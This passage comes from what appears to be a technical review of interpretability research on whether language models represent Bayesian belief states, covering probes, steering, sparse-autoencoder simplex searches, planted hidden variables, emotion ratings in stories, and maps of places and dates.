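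On this account, the point halfway between the 300 corner and the 700 corner represents even odds between the two means, and not a mean of 500. The following check, which is not in the study, works out what should happen to the spread. Mixing the two distributions in equal parts gives a mean of 500 and a variance of 100² + 200², so the standard deviation is about 224. The result is different if steering averages the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a normal distribution these are −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), up to a constant, and the average for 300 and 700 is

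−[(x − 500)² + 200²] / (2 × 100²)

The 200² is the same for every x, so normalizing the probabilities removes it. This leaves N(500, 100), with a spread of exactly 100.

The steering result is closer to the mixture, but it does not establish that the model stores probabilities linearly. Only a rescaling and a linear map separate the last layer's output from the logits, so steering in a straight line there should roughly average the logits. If the model's forecasts were exactly normal, the standard deviation would stay at 100 or shrink slightly. But if each forecast spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 0 to 999, its own standard deviation rises only to about 105, while averaging the logits of two such forecasts gives about 194. A wide spread after steering is therefore compatible with averaging either probabilities or logits. A better test would fit a linear map from the activations to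 the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each mean, as the toy experiments did for hidden states.

The researchers also tried to predict the whole surface by adding the effect of changing the mean to the effect of changing the spread, but the prediction failed away from the starting point. This is unsurprising in the last layer, because the logits of a normal distribution contain the term μx/σ², so the effect of changing the mean depends on the spread.

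### Hidden Markov models in the prompt

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov models (HMMs), which emit tokens according to a hidden state that changes from step to step. The HMMs had 2 to 64 hidden states. Each prompt contained only emitted tokens, so the language model had to infer both the HMM's rules and its current state. Given up to 2,048 tokens, the language models often came close to the accuracy of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states and had access to the true rules. They generally learned faster and more reliably than the standard method for fitting an HMM to data.

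The models did best on HMMs that were fairly predictable and in which the influence of earlier states faded quickly. That influence shrinks roughly as λ₂ⁿ over n steps, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. After ten steps, about 0.1% remains if λ₂ is 0.5, and about 90% if it is 0.99. When the influence faded slowly, the models took longer to learn and a larger gap remained at the end. With the randomness held constant, the number of hidden states made no difference.

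In HMMs where the influence of earlier tokens fades quickly, a predictor given the true rules but only the last few tokens did almost as well as one given all the previous tokens. Near-perfect accuracy on these HMMs is therefore weak evidence that a model maintains a full belief state.

The same approach had mixed success on data from animals. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, a language model predicted the choices of mice in a visual task with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for an HMM-based model designed by neuroscientists. When rats had to learn which of two options was currently more rewarding, adding trials to the prompt barely improved the language model's predictions, which were much worse than a specialised model's.

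In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) then looked for belief states inside the models. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B sequences from a three-state HMM and fitted a linear probe to the main directions of variation in its activations. With 243 directions, the probe recovered the ideal belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The recovered beliefs formed a triangle with a fractal-like structure similar to the one in toy transformers, although it was visibly noisy. This is the closest counterpart in a natural-language model to the Mess3 result.

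To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced part or all of the activation with that from a different sequence, and checked whether the next forecast moved towards the one implied by that sequence. For an HMM with noisy tokens and a long memory, patching worked in later layers but failed in layers 0 to 2, even when they replaced the whole activation, although the probe could already recover the belief there. Later layers can still attend to the original tokens, so they probably rebuilt the original forecast.

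Dai and colleagues also compared the belief state with simpler quantities that could guide the forecast. One was the bigram forecast, which depends only on the current token. Probes could read it easily in every case, but changing it affected the output only in HMMs where each token nearly identified the hidden state. The most effective candidate that a model could compute without knowing the HMM's rules was a weighted sum of contributions from the last few tokens, with weights estimated from the prompt. A one-layer transformer they trained on a single HMM used almost exactly this kind of sum.

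They conclude that pretrained models approximate Bayesian updating using a limited window of recent tokens, instead of carrying an exact belief forward from token to token. This resembles the constrained updates in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, which also add up separate contributions from individual tokens. But the interventions can't establish which of the two the models use, because an exact belief and a forecast from recent tokens usually change together, so an edit aimed at one will often change the other.

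A probe also recovered the ideal beliefs accurately from OLMo-2-1B, the other model Dai and colleagues tested, but no intervention moved its forecasts to the right answer, not even replacing the entire activation. Replacing the whole activation in the last layer makes the model output its own forecast for the sequence the replacement came from, so that forecast must already have been poor. The model therefore did not use the information in its activations that it needed for a good forecast.

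### Small Bayesian test models and open language models

Agarwal and colleagues use the term "Bayesian wind tunnels" for tasks where the posterior is known and memorisation is impossible. In one of them, a small transformer is given examples from a random one-to-one pairing of two lists. With ten items in each list, there are about 3.6 million possible pairings. On average, the transformer's uncertainty was within 0.1 bits of the ideal.

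In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for the same behaviour in open language models. Their prompts contained up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. They calculated how uncertain an ideal observer should be after each set of labels, and compared this with the uncertainty of the model's prediction. They also compared it with the position of the model's last-layer representation along the main direction of variation in that layer.

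| Model | Average error in uncertainty (bits) | Correlation of last-layer position with ideal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The researchers attribute DeepSeek-V2-Lite's poor result to its compressed form of attention. They read the other results as evidence that pretrained models update along the same kind of geometry as the small test models, but less accurately.

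These errors are large for a choice between two labels, which involves at most 1 bit of uncertainty. Under the study's formula for the labels, eight positive labels in a row should raise the probability of another positive label only to 0.81, which leaves 0.70 bits. If the ideal uncertainty is the uncertainty about this next label, a predictor that ignored the examples and always reported 1 bit would never be wrong by more than 0.30 bits. Four of the five models had an average error above 0.30 bits.

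One of the controls is also hard to interpret. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the words in a prompt, the activations no longer moved steadily as examples were added. They expected this because they treated shuffled labels as useless evidence. But their formula depends only on the number of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change, so an ideal observer's uncertainty should have fallen exactly as before.

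Agarwal and colleagues got clearer evidence by removing the direction associated with uncertainty from five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The direction's correlation with the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of that uncertainty changed by less than 1%. They describe the direction as a trace of the inference rather than the mechanism that performs it.

### Maps of words learned from a prompt

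Pretrained models can also rearrange their representations of familiar words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4 × 4 grid. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a random walk on the grid, in which each word neighbours the one before. For each word, they averaged its activations over the last 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. The same happened with rings and hexagonal grids, and in other Llama and Gemma models.

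The model retained the words' original meanings. When the days of the week were placed around a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth directions. Even so, with enough context the model predicted the next day according to the new ring.

A model might produce such a picture without constructing a map. Suppose the activation for each word also contains a trace of the previous word. Averaging over many visits then mixes each word's activation with those of its neighbours, which brings neighbouring words closer together and can reproduce the layout of the grid. This alone would not explain why the grid became clearer with longer context, since the averages always covered 50 tokens. Park and colleagues argue against simple copying because the model's accuracy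 did not follow the curve expected if it could reuse any word after seeing it once or twice. That result rules out perfect copying, but not copying that becomes more reliable as the model sees more examples.

In a small causal test, they also changed the current word's activation to match another word's position along the main directions, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the ring, this happened 61% of the time when they changed two directions and 77% when they changed three, compared with 20% without a change. On the grid, the figures were 57%, 68% and 17%. The map-like directions therefore affect the next prediction but do not fully determine it.

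In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues replicated the geometry in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2-13B, then tested whether the models could use it for anything else. The models reliably continued the random walk when it formed the start of their reply. They struggled when the same walk appeared in the user's message and they had to supply the next word in their reply, although the geometry in their activations was just as clear.

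A second task required the models to learn a rule about positions on the map. After a random walk, the prompt gave several word pairs that followed the rule (for example, the second word was two steps below the first) and asked the model to complete another pair. The open models reached about 40% accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid and generally did poorly on the other layouts. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so trouble learning the rule does not fully explain the failures. The words' activations also reflected the grid less clearly in the example pairs than during the walk.

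Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some did well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

It is unclear whether better prompts can overcome the problem. Lepori and colleagues added solved examples to the start of the prompt, and the open models still did poorly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion stated in its title. Its prompts repeat the whole exercise several times, each time with a random walk and solved pairs. The model must give a word two steps away from the starting word, because it could find a direct neighbour by copying from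 the walk. For the same reason, the test excludes pairs whose answer appeared exactly two places before or after the starting word in the walk.

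## Belief states in natural-looking and ordinary text

The right answer is known for random numbers and tokens from a hidden Markov model, but they look nothing like the text that language models learn from. When a model processes ordinary text, such as a short story, it may well track the mood, but nobody can calculate what an ideal reader should believe about the mood after each sentence. Three studies from 2026 approach this problem, each with less control over the hidden variable than the one before.

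### A hidden variable planted in generated text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used Google's Gemma-2-2B to write the training text for another language model. Jerpelea picked eight of the roughly 16,000 directions, called latents, in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma. The eight were nearly at right angles to one another, did not fire together on ordinary text, and changed Gemma's output when added to its activations.

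Jerpelea added one of these eight directions to Gemma's residual stream at every token as it generated text. A hidden Markov chain with eight states arranged in a ring determined the direction. At each token, the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 or moved to one of the two neighbouring states, each with probability 0.025, so a state lasted about 20 tokens on average. This produced 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, which read like slightly incoherent web text.

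Since Jerpelea controlled the steering, an ideal observer's belief about the hidden state is computable. The observer knows the transition probabilities and can run Gemma under each of the eight directions to see how likely each makes the next token. After token x, the probability of state j is

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) Tᵢⱼ Pⱼ(x | text so far)

where b is the previous belief, Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and Pⱼ is Gemma's forecast when steered in direction j. Suppose the observer is certain of state 3, and the next token is twice as likely under direction 4 as under any other. The probability of state 4 was 2.5% before the token and is 4.9% after it. For an observer who thought the chain could jump to any other state, it would go from 0.7% to 1.4%. Knowing the ring therefore helps most just after a switch.

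This calculation is exact only if earlier steering affects later tokens through the visible text alone. A transformer normally stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these would have carried the steering forward, so at every step Jerpelea recomputed them without steering. Unlike in the toy sources, each forecast Pⱼ depends on all the text so far, so a good predictor needs both the belief about the ring and other information about that text.

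Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the documents, without giving it the hidden states. A linear map from its best layer to the ideal belief had an R² of 0.49 on new documents. The most probable state according to this map was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer. Even the ideal observer makes many errors because each token carries little evidence about the state, and the state often changes before enough evidence builds up.

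Two control models provide baselines for these scores. The first was trained on text that Gemma wrote without steering. Its R² was low, but it still identified the state more often than chance because the eight directions are ordinary features of text. The second was trained on text steered with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying in a state, but each change of state was equally likely to lead to any of the other seven. Tested on the ring documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. A network can therefore achieve most of the main model's score by recognising which direction is active, without having learned the order of the ring.

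Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to knowledge of the transitions. To check this, Jerpelea scored only the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring barely helps, and found no difference between the two models. But the two kinds of document are alike until the first switch, so this check cannot show whether the control did worse afterwards because it lacked the transition rule or because the later text was unfamiliar in some other way.

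The result extends the linear readout of beliefs from toy tokens to something close to prose, but the fit is much looser than the 0.985 Ray and colleagues reached with toy tokens. Jerpelea also tested only one ring, one set of latents and one writer, and did not change the activations to see whether the model uses the belief.

### Whether the eight states form a ring

Jerpelea also examined how the model arranges the eight states, by averaging the activations over all tokens written in each state to get one point per state. In layers 9 to 11, the points formed a circle when projected onto the two directions of greatest variation, and their order matched the order of the ring.

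Memory of earlier tokens could produce this circle by itself, as it could the maps of words that Park and colleagues found in Llama, because traces of the previous state bring neighbouring points closer together. To remove this effect, Jerpelea recomputed the averages using only tokens from before the first switch, and the circle disappeared from the two leading directions.

A weaker ring remained in other directions. Jerpelea looked for two vectors u and v such that the average activation for state i is close to

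u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

which places the states around a circle in ring order. The best fit explained 38% of the variation among the eight points. That is not far above what an arbitrary order would give, because the average over all possible orders must be 2/7, or 29%, whatever the points are. But eight states can go around a circle in 2,520 different orders, and the true one fitted better than all the others. In both control models, the true order ranked near the middle. The ring is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, even though it accounts for a small part of how the model arranges the states.

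The arrangement of the states may follow from belief geometry, though Jerpelea treats the two as separate. When the chain is in state 3, an ideal observer still assigns some probability to states 2 and 4, since the chain could have moved to either. The average belief for state 3 is therefore closer to the average beliefs for states 2 and 4 than to that for state 7. A network that stored beliefs linearly would show a ring for this reason alone.

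Simple word statistics are another possible cause. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word-embedding models and use it to explain why representations of calendar months form a circle. Jerpelea's documents have a similar symmetry, because words typical of neighbouring states tend to occur near each other. The control with random jumps can't separate this explanation from belief tracking, because its training text had neither ring-like transitions nor ring-like word statistics.

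### A search for simplexes in Gemma

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief geometry in Gemma-2-9B as it processed web pages instead of controlled text. Because the hidden variables behind web pages are unknown, there are no ideal beliefs to fit a probe to. Levinson therefore searched for the shape that the toy experiments predict. If a model tracks a variable with three possible values and represents its uncertainty linearly, some part of its activations should fill a triangle.

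Levinson started with the 16,384 latents of a published SAE for layer 20 and grouped those whose directions lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace, since they might encode one variable together. For each group, Levinson summed the latents' contributions to the residual stream at each token, then fitted a network called AANet to the sums. AANet represents every point as a weighted average of a few extreme points, the corners of a simplex. The weights, called barycentric coordinates, are never negative and sum to one, so they could be probabilities.

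Levinson tried simplices with two to seven corners for each group of latents and kept the groups in which the error stopped falling sharply at three or more corners. A simplex with two corners is a line segment, which looks the same as an ordinary linear feature. Thirteen groups of 4 to 26 latents remained, eleven with three corners and two with four.

Before this, Levinson tested the method on a small transformer trained on a five-part toy source like that of Shai and colleagues. The method found a separate group of latents for each part, and the groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. This shows that the method can find belief geometry when it is there. The geometry it finds need not be a simplex, because two of the five parts were Bloch Walks, whose beliefs fill a disc.

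### The tiling artefact

A triangle can appear without any representation of uncertainty. Levinson labelled one of the thirteen groups as distinguishing instructional text, promotional text and metadata. If such a group had one latent for each kind of text, and only one were active at a time, the activations would sit near three corners. AANet would fit a triangle to them even if the model never represented a passage as 60% likely to be instructions and 40% likely to be advertising. Levinson calls this a "tiling artifact", because each latent covers its own region of a shared space, like a tile.

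Levinson's main test assumes that in a tiled group, the best single latent contains all the information useful for prediction. For each group, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and predicted each log-probability linearly, first from the barycentric coordinates and then from each latent separately. A group passed if the coordinates predicted significantly better than the best latent did. Levinson ran the test once on samples near the corners and once on samples from the interior, where mixtures should matter most.

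| Group | Interpretation of the corners | Passed near corners | Passed in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | yes | yes | not tested |
| 512_229 | Simple, formal and complex syntax | yes | yes | not tested |
| 512_471 | Grammatical person and complexity | no | yes | not tested |
| 512_504 | Function words, nouns, predicates | no | yes | not tested |
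| 768_596 | Third, first and second person | yes | no | 0.419 |
| Eight other groups | Various | no | no | up to 0.356 |
| Three null groups | None | no | no | 0.150 to 0.358 |

Five of the thirteen groups passed at least once. Levinson also made three null groups by sorting the latents at random and keeping groups that met the same geometric screening criteria. None of these null groups passed. One caption in the paper mentions a null group that passed in the interior, but the results printed below it show none. In group 512_181, which had the clearest advantage, the coordinates had an average R² of 0.61 near the corners, compared with 0.54 for the best latent. In the interior, the figures were 0.24 and 0.16.

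Five of the thirteen real groups passed and none of the three null groups did, which is only weak evidence that the two kinds of group differ. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was real or null, all five passes would still fall among the real groups 29% of the time. The paper's tiny p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, come from comparing 50 tokens within one group, so they don't measure the difference between real and null groups. Two of the null groups were also much larger than any real group, with 47 and 51 latents.

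### Whether the test can identify a simplex

The test doesn't reliably exclude tiling either. Suppose that instructions, advertising and metadata are equally common, and that the log-probability of some word is −2 in instructions, −4 in advertising and −6 in metadata. A latent that fires only on instructions can't distinguish advertising from metadata, so it explains 75% of the variation, and no other single latent does better. The coordinates of the triangle distinguish all three and explain all of the variation. The group would therefore pass the test near the corners even though the model never represents a mixture.

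Samples from the interior are more informative, but many shapes other than simplexes also have an interior, or a curve that AANet could place in the simplex's interior. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Specifying a position on a circle takes two coordinates. A latent that fires around Wednesday does little to distinguish Saturday from Sunday, so coordinates that locate all seven days would outperform it.

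Curved features of this kind are common, and SAEs usually split them up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as years, weekdays, colours and temperature. Each concept formed a curved shape with a few dimensions, but the SAEs spread it over many partly redundant latents. For years, some latents tracked the decade and others the last digit. For temperature, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's own account of the work, describes one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Training might favour such splitting because, even on a plain circle, an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by using more latents, each active on a shorter arc (*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, 2025).

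When latents tile a curve in this way, each contains only part of the signal, so the group should usually predict better than any single latent. Levinson's test can therefore show that a group encodes more than one dimension of useful information, but it can't distinguish a simplex from a circle, a disc or several unrelated features. Levinson concedes part of this for the strongest group, 512_181, whose 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of representing one belief.

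A fairer comparison for a triangle would use the best pair of latents, since three weights that sum to one contain two free numbers. A more specific test would check whether the next-token probabilities halfway between two corners are the average of those at the corners, as they should be if the points represent beliefs. For example, a word with probability 0.4 at one corner and 0.1 at the other should have probability 0.25 at the midpoint. Levinson fitted log-probabilities, and a straight line in log-probability would give 0.2 at the midpoint.

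The search could also have missed real belief geometry. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups of latents for colours, days and temperature from patterns of joint activity, but not from the similarity of the latents' directions. Levinson's clustering is more flexible than a comparison of directions, because it can group latents at right angles to each other if they share a subspace, but it also ignores when the latents fire.

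### Steering between corners

Levinson also tried to move the model from one corner to another by adding the direction between them to the residual stream. A second language model then judged whether the continuation matched the description of the target corner. Levinson ran this test only on the eight groups whose corners had sufficiently recognisable descriptions. These did not include any of the four groups that had passed in the interior.

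Group 768_596, whose corners seemed to stand for third, first and second person, had the highest score, 0.419, but one null group reached 0.358. Each score is the best across several steering strengths and durations, which raises the scores of real and null groups alike. The difference is therefore too small to be strong evidence by itself.

This group is the only one supported by both prediction and steering, and Levinson presents it as the main positive result, but the evidence for a triangle is weak. The judge recognised the second-person corner in only 6.9% of unsteered samples, although 8,258 of the 10,536 samples near any corner were near that one. That corner may be where the model's activations lie by default. Steering worked mainly between the other two corners, which is consistent with an ordinary linear feature that separates first person from third. If the model represented degrees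 of belief between the corners, the coordinates should have helped with prediction in the interior. They predicted nothing there (an R² of −0.003), while the best latent had an R² of 0.093.

### Emotions in stories

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, chose a variable in advance instead of searching for one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct synthetic short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far, from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and divided by ten. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls and recovers after the rescue.

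The researchers then ran the stories through the model without any questions and fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each sentence. At layer 9, the probes predicted the model's ratings for new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations therefore contained the information behind the ratings before anyone asked about emotions. Whether 0.09 is a small error depends on how much the ratings vary, because always guessing the average rating would give an error equal to their standard deviation.

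The study's most striking figure, a correlation of 0.92, compares distances on two maps rather than the ratings and activations themselves. The researchers made one two-dimensional map of six emotions from the ratings and another from the activations, then correlated the 15 distances between emotions on one map with those on the other. Emotions close together on one map tend to be close on the other. The correlation was 0.89 for six types of story, such as adventure and tragedy, and 0.71 for a set of unrelated concepts, so a good part of the agreement doesn't depend on the concepts forming a natural family. The map of ratings also resembled human judgements of how pleasant and how intense the emotions are.

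Bigelow and colleagues also steered the activations. Adding a probe's direction at one layer had no lasting effect because later layers reversed the change, but adding directions across seven layers changed the ratings. Adding a direction computed from the difference between average activations for two sets of text worked at a single layer. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the distances between emotions on the map partly predicted these side effects (correlation 0.65).

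These interventions show that the directions influence the model's answers about a story. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the same information to predict how the story continues, because the researchers measured the effect on ratings, not on the next sentence. A test closer to the toy experiments would be to steer the emotion at one sentence and check whether the model's probabilities for later words change as an ideal reader's would.

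Bigelow and colleagues call the ratings beliefs, but the word means something different in the toy experiments. A rating of 5 for sadness could mean that the model is certain the story is moderately sad, or that it is divided between 0 and 10. A belief state would distinguish these cases, but the averaged score does not. The six ratings also need not sum to one, because a story can be both sad and frightening. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* says the researchers trust the ratings in this case because the probes predict them so well. The probes' accuracy is evidence that the ratings reflect something inside the model, but it can't show that they are right given the text.

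### Variables without a true posterior

A better instrument would not solve this last problem. The matrices of Mess3 determine exactly how much one token should change a belief, but a story has no agreed list of possible moods, no known probability that one mood follows another, and no known probability of a given sentence under each mood. Two careful readers could disagree about all of these without either being wrong. Levinson faces the same difficulty with grammatical person and specificity of reference, and concludes that the field first needs datasets with a reliable label for each position in the simplex.

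Jerpelea's method supplies such labels by adding an artificial variable to text. Another approach uses a task in ordinary language with a small, explicit set of unknowns. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a model helps a user choose flights and has to infer the user's preferences over several rounds. The belief an ideal assistant would hold can be computed after each round. In fine-tuned models, linear probes recovered that belief from the middle layers onwards. However, the paper says that its probes cannot show whether the belief affects the model's predictions.

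### Uncertainty between days of the week

The weekday circle can be used to test the simplex shape more directly, because its possible values, the days, are known and the text can favour one over another. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day.

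When the wording was evenly balanced between two days, the activations stayed close to the direction of one of them and moved 21% to 27% towards the centre of the circle of days. When the wording favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's direction instead. If the model stored a probability for every day linearly, an even split would lie halfway along the straight line between the two days' points. On a regular circle of seven points, that midpoint is 10% nearer the centre than the points themselves for neighbouring days and 78% nearer for days three apart. With balanced wording, the model therefore seems to have represented one day less strongly, rather than a mixture of two.

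This counts against a simple weekday simplex, at least in the plane of the circle. But beliefs about seven days vary in six dimensions, so some of the mixture could lie outside that plane. The sentences are also an imperfect test of belief, because "usually on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday" can describe a flight schedule that varies between two days, and a reader may have no uncertainty about it to represent.

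Gupta and colleagues also collected nearly 50,000 short web excerpts that ended in the name of a day. After they subtracted the shift that each context caused equally for all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. An ideal observer would produce the same pattern, since anyone who has just read "Monday" knows which day the text named. But the gaps are a problem for methods that fit a smooth shape through observed points. When the researchers moved an activation in an early layer steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. A point on a fitted curve or inside a fitted triangle may therefore not correspond to anything the model represents.

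### Beliefs beyond the next token

Much of the evidence from natural-looking and ordinary text, like that from Mess3, could come from a network that represents only its next-token probabilities. Each of Jerpelea's hidden states changes those probabilities, and Levinson chose the tokens whose probability of coming next varied most. RRXOR was a stronger test because some of its belief states give the same next-token probabilities and differ only in their predictions for later tokens.

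Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, applied this stronger test to pretrained models, although with artificial sequences in the prompt. They used three pairs of Qwen models, each with a version from before and a version from after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Linear probes recovered both the whole belief about a hidden Markov model in the prompt and the part of that belief that has no effect on the next token. Post-training changed the best R² for the whole belief by at most 0.05. It changed the R² for the part that doesn't affect the next token by at most 0.06, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model.

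Li and colleagues' toy experiments show that a probe score can stay almost unchanged even when a network has largely stopped using the information being probed. They fine-tuned small transformers on a task in which the right answer depended on only half of the hidden state. Afterward, probes for the part of the other half that affects the next token kept 98% of their original score, but that part's influence on the network's decisions fell to 15% of its original level. The researchers did not measure how post-training on natural tasks affects beliefs about ordinary text.

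Toy transformers tend to keep beliefs about independent parts of a process in separate subspaces, but none of these studies tested for this factoring in natural text. Jerpelea planted only one variable and proposes planting several at once. The studies also didn't test for the geometry that toy transformers learn for a mixture of sources, in which the belief about each source's state shrinks as that source becomes less likely. The closest candidate is Levinson's group for instructional, promotional and metadata text, since a reader could treat these as three sources. Its corners had the most consistent descriptions of the thirteen groups, but its coordinates predicted the next token no better than its best single latent, both near the corners and between them.

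## Known facts and situations represented by language models

Many questions about what a text describes, such as which box holds a watch or where Los Angeles is, have definite answers. Researchers can compare a language model's activations with these answers, much as they compare Othello-GPT's activations with the state of the board.

### Beakers, keys and chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether BART and T5, two models pretrained on ordinary text, represent the situations described in two kinds of passage. Alchemy passages list the liquid in each of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, mix or drain them. TextWorld passages come from a text adventure in which a player handles objects such as keys and chests. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue these passages, froze the weights, and trained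 a linear probe to predict which statements, such as "the chest is open", were true at the end.

The table gives the percentage of beakers or objects for which the probe got every statement right, and the percentage of passages for which it got the whole situation right.

| Source of the activations or guess | Alchemy, each beaker | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, each object | TextWorld, whole situation |
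|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Most of the improvement over random weights comes from pretraining on ordinary text, so this result is better evidence about natural-language models than a network trained only on games could provide. The single-beaker scores are less impressive than they look, because a probe on random weights scores within 11 points of a probe on T5.

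Li and colleagues also edited the representations. They used two Alchemy passages with the same opening description, one that then emptied the first beaker and one that then emptied the second. In the passage that emptied the first beaker, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the other passage. The result corresponds to no real text, but it should represent both beakers as empty. After this edit, 75% of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original passages. Similar edits gave Othello-GPT boards that no legal game can reach.

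Unlike most later language models, BART and T5 have an encoder that reads a passage in both directions. The vectors for a beaker's opening description can therefore reflect an instruction several sentences later, and the Alchemy probe decoded the beaker's final contents from those vectors. A model that reads only from left to right cannot revise its vectors for earlier words, so it has to record changes somewhere else or work out their effects when it needs them.

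*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) gives a less favourable account based on models' predictions instead of probes, suggesting that the models either fail to capture the state or fail to use it. The editing experiment shows that the models make some use of the state, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine whether errors in the represented state caused the models' wrong continuations.

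### Maps and timelines

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for facts that a model learned in training. Gurnee and Tegmark ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Meta's Llama-2 models, then fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each name or headline. For the largest model, the probes predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.91 and the year of a historical figure's death with an R² of 0.84. For places within New York City, the R² was only 0.36.

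A probe could predict locations well without the model containing a map. If the model has a separate direction for each country, a probe trained on coordinates can learn to add France's latitude whenever the "France" direction is active, placing every French town in the middle of France. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by training probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right position.

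Barenholtz, who recovered much of the same information from static word vectors, shows that a high score doesn't require locating places within their countries. Always guessing the average coordinates of a place's country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probe's R² there fell below zero, so its predictions were worse than always guessing the continent's average position. Probes probably did better on left-out countries because they could use data from neighbouring countries.

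Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation for why word statistics contain so much geography. If how often two places are mentioned together depends on the distance between them, a linear probe can recover their coordinates from word vectors learned from those statistics. But stored associations don't fully explain how accurately probes recover locations from language models. Barenholtz trained a probe on static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which already separate the different meanings of names like Paris and Washington. Its median error was still 2,448 km, compared with 758 km for Llama-2-7B.

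The evidence that models use these representations is thin. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that activity at different values, the model changed its completion of sentences such as "[title] by [artist] was written in 19". This shows that the neuron affects which date the model recalls, but not that the model reasons with a timeline, for example to work out whether two people could have met. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that such representations belong to a larger model used for inference, but say they have not shown this.

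### Who believes what is in the cup

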